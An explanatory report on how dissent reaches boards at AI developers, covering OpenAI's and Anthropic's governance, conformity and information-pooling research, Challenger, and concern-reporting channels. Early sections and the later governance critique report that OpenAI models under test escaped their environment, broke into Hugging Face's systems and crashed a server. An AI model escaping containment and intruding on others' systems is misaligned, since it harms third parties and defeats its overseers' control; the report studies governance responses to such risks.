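# Internal dissent at AI developers and dissenting voices in board-level safety decisions

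## How safety decisions are made at an AI developer

AI developers train large AI models and sell access to them. Several times a year, each developer has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, and people inside the company do not always agree. Dissent here means an employee, executive or director openly disagreeing with one of the company's decisions or plans. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees.

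How far a dissenter can get depends a good deal on company law. In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and the directors choose the chief executive. The general public has no role in this process. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. Lawyers who advised Anthropic explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this form lets a board pursue profit, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects at the same time. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this permission was not enough, because only stockholders could still hold the directors to account, so it gave an independent trust the power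 to elect directors. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, kept a nonprofit in control of its business.

### What people disagree about, and how

Most disputes are about whether to release a model, whether to pause its training or testing, or whether to disclose a problem to regulators, affected parties, investors or the public. One incident can raise several of these questions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and policy advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reconstructed the sequence largely from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that nobody had to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company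 patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. It told the public on 21 July. Anyone at OpenAI who argued for a pause in early July was probably arguing with people well below the board.

The mildest form of dissent is a spoken or written objection to the people making the decision. A more formal step is to file a report through a concern channel, a defined route for staff to raise a safety worry with someone who has the power to act on it. Only directors and committee members can cast a dissenting vote. Resignation and public warning come last, usually after internal objections have failed, and people often combine them. When Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's leaders on safety, left in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the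 criticism and said the company had a lot more to do.

Some critics of AI developers join their boards. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular.

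### One release at OpenAI, from the bottom up

At OpenAI, the research teams that train and test a new model send their results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that assesses the risks and recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. The group can only advise. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explained that chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. Researchers can raise objections with their team or the group, and the group can raise them with Altman, but up to this point in the process only he or his delegate can stop anything.

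The advisory group's standing is also less secure than it might seem because it rests on a company policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Violating this new framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework omits the Preparedness Framework's provision making the advisory group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. An employee who complains that managers bypassed the group would therefore be relying on the Preparedness Framework, which has weaker legal backing.

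The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who oversee safety, sits above the chief executive and is the first point in the process where people outside management can overrule it. The committee can require changes or halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its questions before the final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and nobody had pushed back. The testimony is good evidence that the committee affects releases, but poor evidence of how it would act in a serious dispute, because Kolter described none and the public does not know which models he meant or what worried the members.

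OpenAI has two boards above this level. The public benefit corporation's board runs the business and oversees Altman, who is also a member. The other board governs the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns 26% of the business and holds special stock giving it the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, whose directors owe their duty to the mission and not to investors.

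### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. The concession most relevant to dissent requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity.

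The rule helps a director who wants to hold a model back, because colleagues cannot properly answer that the delay will cost a billion dollars or upset investors before a share sale. But its limits are unclear. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". It also has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. The mission is broad enough that a supporter of early release can also appeal to it, by arguing that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals.

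Other concessions cover board membership, resources and oversight. Kolter may sit only on the Foundation's board, though he can observe meetings of the corporation's board. At least one more director had to serve on the Foundation's board alone within a year of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain complained in early September 2026 that OpenAI had named nobody. Christiano's appointment that month as a Foundation director and non-voting observer of the corporation's board appears to have met the requirement. The corporation must also give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and send its leaders to regular meetings with the offices of the attorneys general. The California attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

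### Anthropic's trust, founders and seven seats

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of management and investors, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker. Stockholders elect the other three, and the seven co-founders control that vote but not the Trust's four seats. Through a company called Founder LLC, they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to cast it, so any four of them decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted. Buyers of ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

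It is hard to identify every director appointed by the Trust. In April 2026 Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now formed a majority. According to R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026), Anthropic had publicly credited the Trust with only three directors. They were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, recorded that Kreps left in May. That left six directors: Hastings, Narasimhan, the former White House official Chris Liddell, Yasmin Razavi, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. Kingston first took Liddell for the unnamed Trust appointee and then thought Daniela Amodei more likely. When Anthropic announced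 Liddell's appointment, it said only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board. NDTV Profit and Financial Express, describing the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its share sale, both give the Trust a majority of the seats but do not say which directors hold them. If Kingston's guess about Daniela Amodei is right, a founder and senior executive has held one of the seats meant to balance the founders.

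Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. A Reuters report in The Standard named its members as Narasimhan and Liddell but did not mention a power to halt releases, which OpenAI's committee has. The prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision on a risky model. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence". Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. In practice, a researcher who objects to a release is trying to persuade the chief executive, or directors who can overrule him through their general authority over management.

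The Trust is further removed from these decisions. Its special class of stock entitles it to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, and the trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions, especially those about AI risks. They cannot veto a model or, as NDTV Profit pointed out, dismiss Dario Amodei. To stop a release they thought reckless, they would have to replace directors and wait for the new majority to act, whereas a company can release a model in an afternoon. Anthropic never expected the Trust to intervene day to day. It described the Trust's purpose as shaping incentives so that leaders test future models carefully for catastrophic risks and do not put being first to market above everything else.

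Much then depends on who the trustees are. Anthropic's board chose the first five, including Christiano, years before he joined OpenAI's nonprofit. Since then the existing trustees have picked new ones in consultation with the company. When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity and that it pays them only for their time. The announcement listed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as a fellow trustee. Early in August he became the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly as a trustee, but a trust whose members can later take senior jobs at the company is less independent than one might assume from the rule against owning its shares.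 By late October the trustees were Bernanke, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one of the five places vacant, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. None of the four made a career in AI safety research, so a dissenter with a technical argument might need help explaining it to them.

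Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation with no trust or foundation electing any of its directors. An objection escalated beyond the lab's chief executive goes to Google's management and then to Alphabet's board, which also oversees search, advertising and cloud computing.

### Are the structures weaker than they look?

Critics have long suspected that investors could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post written well before the company went public, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic's own 2023 account supports his argument, because it describes how a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required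 majority rises as the Trust gains power, but Anthropic did not give the percentages in that account.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has studied the same clause and likes it. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, described a paper in which he and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, compared Anthropic and OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors whom it could not easily remove. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli distributor. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the distributor the rights permanently. Fried sees a similar pattern at OpenAI, where the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. He thinks guardians who fear removal will push where they can and back off when investors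 strongly object.

Fried and Stein-Perlman largely agree on what would happen under pressure but differ on whether it would be a good thing. A trust that eventually gives way may still improve many ordinary decisions by getting careful people onto the board and making managers explain themselves. It will be of little use in the extreme case that Anthropic gave as its reason for having a trust: a single decision with enormous stakes and strong financial pressure against the trust's position. The share sale may also have changed who can override the trust. If the supermajority needed to do so counts votes on the same basis as general shareholder matters, nobody can now reach it without the founders.

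At OpenAI, critics object to overlapping boards and limited capacity for oversight. Almost every Foundation director also sits on the corporation's board, so the overseers are largely overseeing themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, thinks the settlement with the attorneys general is stronger than earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The safety committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. It also could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face break-in. This weakness seems more serious than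 the overlap, because a power to halt releases does nothing about a danger that arises during testing if the committee never hears of it.

In its defence, OpenAI can point to the delays Kolter described and to Christiano's arrival, and it has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the break-in. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring when he testified in the Musk case. He said that the corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. Anthropic has openly called the Trust an experiment, one it was not ready in 2023 to recommend to others, and it defends the override clause by arguing that nobody gets a design like this right the first time. After Altman's dismissal, its general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients worried about their money and contracts that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. An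 employee who was counting on the board to stop a dangerous release might have found that answer less comforting.

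## Why an organisation may want people who disagree

Letting people object slows decisions and can strain working relationships, but the objector may be right. Since the 1950s psychologists have found other benefits, which can arise even when the objector is wrong. An objection can free colleagues to say what they already think, and it can get a group to discuss facts that only one person would otherwise have known. Most of this evidence comes from experiments on students, and studies of real working teams are much less encouraging.

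### What one ally does

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic experiment on conformity. Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, sat seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked each in turn which of three lines matched the length of a fourth. People doing the task without any pressure got it wrong less than 1% of the time. But all the students except one were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer, most of them before the remaining student's turn. The 123 real subjects, from three colleges, went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

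Asch's subjects made errors 3.6% of the time when they faced one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. Adding more opponents, even up to 15, made little further difference. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. When Asch gave the subject one partner who answered correctly, errors fell to a quarter of their previous level.

The ally helped even when wrong. In one version of the experiment, Asch planted a dissenter who always chose a line further from the truth than the majority's choice, and the subjects' errors dropped to 9%. They can't have been copying the dissenter's answers, so apparently it was enough to see someone else disagree with the majority.

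In another version, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. Subjects began to conform about as often as people who had never had an ally. When the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, conformity rose less. If people in companies behave the same way, an objector who publicly gives in may silence more colleagues than one who resigns.

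A release decision differs from Asch's task because the right answer is seldom obvious. A researcher who gives way to seven experienced colleagues about an ambiguous test result may simply be learning from them. Asch's finding applies best when people think something is wrong but keep quiet, as many of his subjects did when they suspected that the others were mistaken. Everyone who yielded also underestimated how often they had done so, so a company that asks its staff whether they feel pressure to conform will probably get too low a figure.

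### Facts that only one person holds

Groups can also miss important facts when nobody feels any pressure. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had four bad points, but A had eight good points while B and C had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In the other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Together the four still had all the information, and the experimenters had warned them that the others might know things they did not. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

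This happens partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. In a group of four, a fact known to one person has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to mention facts that favour the option they already prefer, so the discussion repeats what they already know and confirms their first impressions. When Stasser and Titus distributed the facts in a way that favoured B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

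Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, ran a similar experiment in which groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of a group's decision depended only on how much the group discussed facts that just one member knew. The same could happen at an AI developer. A tester might have seen a model behave oddly once, and an engineer on another team might have seen network traffic that nobody can explain, but each thinks their observation is too small to bring up.

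Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the facts about A, so they arranged for half the members of some groups to lean towards B and half towards C. But only 12% of those groups chose A, against 24% of the groups that leaned towards B alone, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Twenty years later, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) ran a better test in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. In the earlier experiment, the researchers had handed out facts and hoped these would produce the intended preferences, which happened only some of the time. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead formed groups of three according to which of four job candidates each person already preferred. When all three preferred the same wrong candidate, 7% of the groups chose the right one. When they disagreed but were all wrong, 26% did. When they disagreed and one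 of them was right, 62% did.

The rise from 7% to 26% is the surprising result, because nobody in those groups started with the right answer. It is also the less certain one, because it rests on 2 groups out of 28 against 12 out of 46 and only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. There is a plausible explanation for it, though. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and brought out 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. In one unanimous group, the members named their favourite, saw that they agreed and finished without mentioning a single fact. Even when a member did start with the right answer, 38% of groups still chose somebody else.

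### Asking someone to disagree

Managers who want these benefits without the bad feeling often appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the plan in the meeting. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, had doubted for years that this worked. She compared it with authentic dissent, in which the person disagreeing believes what they say.

In the first experiment, which Nemeth recounted in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. They all began with a low figure, under $150,000. The messages they received from the rest of the group were scripted. For some participants, one colleague argued for a much higher sum out of conviction. For others, the colleague used the same words, but because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards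 everyone wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter had considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate had come up with more reasons for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether devil's advocates fail because nobody thinks they believe what they argue. It included a devil's advocate who everyone knew held the view, and who differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to argue for it. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to produce more and better solutions to a management problem. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they cannot change that person's mind.

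Nemeth measured thoughts and ideas, however, and more ideas do not necessarily lead to a better decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cited reviews of other experiments in which devil's advocates improved groups' decisions. In a study of 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their preferred option. A devil's advocate is probably better than no dissenter but worse than a colleague who actually disagrees.

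Sincerity matters less for a red team, the people an AI developer asks to attack its own model. If they get the model to write working malware, the result is evidence whether or not they think the model is dangerous. But someone still has to argue about what the result means, and sincerity matters in that argument.

### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast for the Florida launch site was below freezing. Rubber rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers, including Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to hold back the hot gas. On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), more gas had got past the rings than on any other flight. The engineers wanted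 to wait until it was at least that warm.

NASA's managers on the conference call were unhappy. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers went off the line to talk it over, and Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again until they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without giving the engineers a vote, and told NASA to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

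The engineers were right, but the case they made that night was incomplete. They could point to damage on a cold flight, and others on the call could reply that the rings had also been damaged on a warm one. Nobody showed a chart of all the flights, including those without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later made one. The rings had heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 of the colder ones. NASA and Thiokol already had those figures between them but, like the students choosing a president, did not put them together.

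Two other things went wrong that evening, and either could happen at an AI developer. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but Lund later testified that this time he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the rockets would fail, which they could not do. When the evidence is inconclusive, whoever has to prove their case loses, so a company needs to decide in advance whether those who want a release must show that it is safe or objectors must show that it is not. The second problem was that the senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard that Thiokol had first advised against launching.

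The Challenger case became famous because the engineers who objected to the launch were right. Few people remember launches that went well despite objections, so the case doesn't show how often objectors are right.

### What disagreement costs

*Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) combined the results of earlier studies and found that teams that disagreed more about their task had less satisfied members and performed worse. The correlation with performance was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Management textbooks used to teach the opposite, that arguing about the work was good for a team as long as it did not become personal.

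By 2012 there were many more studies. In *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, de Wit (2013) reported an analysis, carried out with two colleagues, of 116 studies covering 8,880 groups. It no longer found a relationship between disagreement about the task and performance (the correlation was −0.01). The correlation was −0.21 for teams lower down in an organisation and 0.09 for top management teams, although the margin of error for the latter included zero. It was also more favourable in studies that measured the quality of decisions instead of overall performance.

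Both findings would support the case for dissent on a board, but the one about top management teams has not held up. Yuan, Yin and Sun combined 268 samples in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, the largest analysis so far. They again found a small negative correlation (−0.09), with no sign that top management teams were an exception, and they found no measure of performance that reliably improved with disagreement.

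These figures are weaker evidence against dissent than they appear. A correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation between teams, and results differed so much between settings that the true relationship is probably positive in many of them. It is also unclear whether conflict causes poor performance or results from it, because a failing team has more to argue about. Yuan and colleagues found a more negative relationship in studies that measured conflict and performance at the same time, as one would expect if failure causes some of the arguing. The relationship was more favourable when researchers' questionnaires asked about debates and discussions than when they asked about conflict.

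The experiments and the team studies can both be right because they involve different kinds of work. When an experimenter splits the answer between four people, the four can solve the task only by talking. Most teams spend most of their time on work where nobody holds a missing piece, so arguing mainly takes up time. Yuan and colleagues found the most harm in production and service teams. Deciding whether to release a model seems closer to the experimenter's task, since different people have run different tests, and a mistake could do serious damage. An average across ordinary teams would also barely reflect the benefit to a company whose arguments slowed 99 projects and prevented one disaster.

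Factions are the greater concern in this research. In de Wit's analysis, teams performed worse the more closely disagreement about the task was linked to personal conflict. Disagreement about the task was also associated with much lower trust (−0.45). Yuan and colleagues found that struggles over status had the most negative relationship with performance of any kind of conflict (−0.38), though few studies had measured them.

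Safety disputes can easily become personal and factional. Objecting to a release often means opposing whoever has been pushing for it, and people who have lost several such arguments together begin to look like a faction. Managers may then judge the next concern, such as a worrying test result, by who raised it rather than by the evidence.

### Why leaders may not notice that staff are afraid

Even a company with careful staff will get a lot of false alarms. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of models have a serious flaw when the company decides whether to release them, and that staff raise a concern about 60% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 2,000 models, 100 would be flawed and 1,900 sound. Staff would raise concerns about 60 of the flawed models and 190 of the sound ones, so 60 of the 250 concerns, or 24%, would be right.

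A manager who looked into all 250 would find nothing three times out of four, because serious flaws are rare. The manager might come to think of the objectors as people who raise false alarms, which would be unfair, since they are six times as likely to object to a flawed model as to a sound one. If an investigation reliably finds the flaw and lets the company fix it, investigating is worthwhile whenever the harm from a flaw would be more than about four times the cost of the investigation.

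Now suppose that staff see what happened to somebody who spoke up and become half as likely to raise a concern, whether or not the model is flawed. This is known as a chilling effect. They now raise concerns about 30 flawed models and 95 sound ones, so 24% of the models they raise concerns about are still flawed. But the share of flaws that staff report has dropped from 60% to 30%, and 70 flawed models go through without anyone raising a concern, up from 40.

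The 24% stays the same because it depends only on how common flaws are and on the ratio between the two reporting rates. Before anyone speaks, the odds of a flaw are 5 to 95. A concern multiplies those odds by six, the ratio between the rates, which makes them 30 to 95, or 24%. Halving both rates doesn't change that ratio. Leaders who judge the company's health by the quality of the concerns that reach them will therefore see nothing wrong.

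Fear of speaking up may even seem to improve matters, because it probably silences people who are unsure more than people who are certain. If staff reported 30% of the flawed models but only 2% of the sound ones, leaders would hear 68 concerns, and 30 of them would be right. A chief executive could then truthfully report that 44% of concerns had proved justified, up from 24%, even though the company was missing nearly twice as many flawed models.

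The number of concerns does fall, but it would also fall if the models had become safer. A better check is to take flaws that came to light in some other way, such as through users or outside testers, and ask how many someone inside had already noticed. The person asking needs to be someone the staff are not afraid of.

### What is different about AI developers

People who work at an AI developer see test results, failed safeguards and unreleased models that outsiders cannot see. In the weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, any pressure to stop the tests had to come mostly from inside the company.

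Researchers may also have more power than most employees, as a venture capitalist argued in *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary. An experienced AI technologist had told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number had grown, but people who could advance the technology were still very scarce, and the best earned $5 million a year or more. Training a replacement takes years, so a lab that loses its researchers may not recover. He argued that staff could use this leverage to shape how their company tests its models, and even to ask for a representative on the board.

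He acknowledged that probably no single employee can stop a release, and that the leaders control the huge budgets that training requires. People who resign in frustration make way for others, often with similar ideas. Staff also may not use their power for caution. In his most dramatic example, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave en masse after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and they were demanding the chief executive's return. The researchers' scarcity may not last either, since labs will depend less on them as AI systems take over more of their work.

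Some people who worry about AI argue that a company can behave irresponsibly even if everyone who works there is responsible. Investors lose everything whether the company goes bankrupt or destroys the world, they reason, so a company that followed only its financial interests would accept some risk of catastrophe to avoid bankruptcy. Hardly any employee would choose to take that risk, but the company may take it anyway.

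Suppose ten engineers would all prefer to delay a launch, and could stop it if they all refused to work on it. If each expects that anyone who refuses alone will be replaced by someone who will do the work, all ten carry on. Asch's experiment suggests that one open refusal might change what the others do, and the scarcity of researchers makes it harder for managers to replace those who refuse. Neither helps if managers have told only a few people about the danger, because the rest don't know they have a reason to refuse. Recruitment can also make refusal less likely without anybody planning it, because a manager who looks for people who will fit in may end up with people who don't worry much or who keep their worries to themselves.

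This explains how a reckless company could come about, but it does not establish that any existing developer is reckless. It does mean that the good character of the staff, which companies and their critics both like to mention, is a weak safeguard by itself.

Employees who believe that a release is too risky may still help with it because they think a rival would do worse. In their view, a company that falls behind loses its influence over how careful other developers are. They may sometimes be right, but people at several competing developers seem to believe that their rivals would do worse, and they cannot all be right.

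## Getting a concern from staff to the board

A safety concern usually starts with someone well below the board, and several people have to pass it on before any director hears of it. Any of them can unintentionally stop it by assuming that someone else is handling it. A good channel for concerns settles in advance who receives a concern, who investigates it and by when, when directors must hear of it, and what the company tells the person who raised it.

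OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules of this kind. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies and campaigns for the companies to publish these rules.

### Two procedures at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) has separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, including intentional breaches of OpenAI's safety rules. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's models or products could harm customers, other people or society.

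An OpenAI engineer who believes that a manager knowingly skipped a required safety test can report this as misconduct to a manager, HR, the legal department, the Compliance team or the Integrity Line. The Integrity Line is a 24-hour hotline for anonymous reports that opened in April 2024, according to the web page introducing OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two working days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to investigators, who collect documents, interview the people involved and try to establish whether anyone broke a rule. They then agree the outcome with "the appropriate manager". Unless something unusual happens, the engineer gets an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may ask the engineer 30 to 45 days after closing the case whether anyone has punished them for reporting.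 It may also notify the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious enough.

Now suppose the engineer thinks everyone followed the rules but the test is too weak to catch a dangerous model. OpenAI prefers staff to raise this sort of concern in ordinary meetings, because judging it takes a lot of context. An engineer who is uncomfortable doing that, or who has tried it without success, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance discusses the concern with people who know the subject. It can conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision, or it can refer the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

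OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation. The company sets no deadline and never requires Compliance to inform the committee. It promises to tell anonymous reporters when the review is over, but does not promise to give them reasons.

So an engineer gets a timetable when questioning a manager's honesty but not when questioning a model's safety. It is also hard to tell which procedure applies. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern but treats an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. The procedure can therefore depend on whether the manager meant to break the rule, which the engineer may have no way of knowing.

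The case for the lighter procedure is reasonable. Compliance staff are not qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous, but they can judge whether the decision-makers have enough information, so OpenAI asks them to check that. This check would have helped on the night before the Challenger launch, when the senior officials who gave final approval did not know that the engineers had objected. It does not help when the decision-makers know about the objection and have rejected it.

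AIWI considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company. It had grown from 3 pages to 13, and OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI found no right of appeal, no way for a dissatisfied employee to take a concern directly to the safety committee, and too little detail to tell how independent Compliance is of the executives.

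### What Anthropic's staff can report

Anthropic's published channel is narrower and is for reports that the company has failed to comply with its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy, last revised in July 2026, sets rules for assessing and limiting the risks of Anthropic's models. When AIWI reviewed the channel, Anthropic was handling other kinds of misconduct under unpublished policies.

Staff can report anonymously or under their own names. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problems it confirms and keep a record of the report and the findings. The policy contains no deadline in days and no commitment about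 what the person who reported will be told.

Anthropic's rules on informing directors are firmer than OpenAI's. Its board receives a quarterly update on reports of non-compliance, including those that investigators did not substantiate. The company must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

Many serious disagreements, however, are not about compliance. Anthropic's prospectus left it unclear who makes the final decision on a risky model, but its scaling policy explicitly has the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. A researcher who thinks the two officers have judged badly has no breach to report, because the policy gives those officers the right to make that judgement. At OpenAI, a researcher with the same objection could at least file an AI safety concern.

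Anthropic has another way for this kind of disagreement to reach the board. The company asks staff to point out weaknesses in each risk report before the two executives approve it. The report sets out the dangers of the company's models and the case for accepting them. The executives receive the staff comments with the report and, once they have decided, share both with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees also see the final report without redactions, so many people could notice if it leaves something out. Nobody has to file a complaint, which probably makes it easier to be frank.

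However, the directors and trustees normally see the comments only after the decision. An exception applies when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks. The board and the Trust must then both approve the risk report. The trustees have no general power to veto a model, but in this case they can withhold their approval. This exception is set by company policy, which the board can change after consulting the trustees.

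### How the US nuclear regulator answers its own engineers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. Since about 1980, its staff have been able to challenge the agency's decisions through a formal procedure called the differing professional opinion programme.

An employee who disagrees is expected to talk to a supervisor first. If the document is still circulating for signature, the employee can refuse to endorse it and write down why. Managers have to respond in writing, and the objection stays with the document until it reaches the official who signs. Once the agency has decided, the employee can file a differing professional opinion, which sets out the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it and describes what could happen if nothing changes.

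The head of the relevant office then appoints a panel, usually of three people who have not worked on the matter. The employee can suggest names for one of the places. The panel first agrees with the employee on what the disagreement is, then studies the evidence and writes a report with recommendations. The head of the office makes the decision and gives the employee a written answer. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the executive director for operations, the most senior member of the agency's staff. The NRC publishes a summary of the outcome and can publish the whole file if the employee wants.

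One example is Michael Peck, who had spent five years as the NRC's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In July 2013 he filed an opinion arguing that new research on nearby earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence. He thought it should shut down until its owner could show that it would withstand stronger shaking. The panel and the head of the office both disagreed with him. The executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014, about 14 months after he filed the opinion, and the plant kept running throughout.

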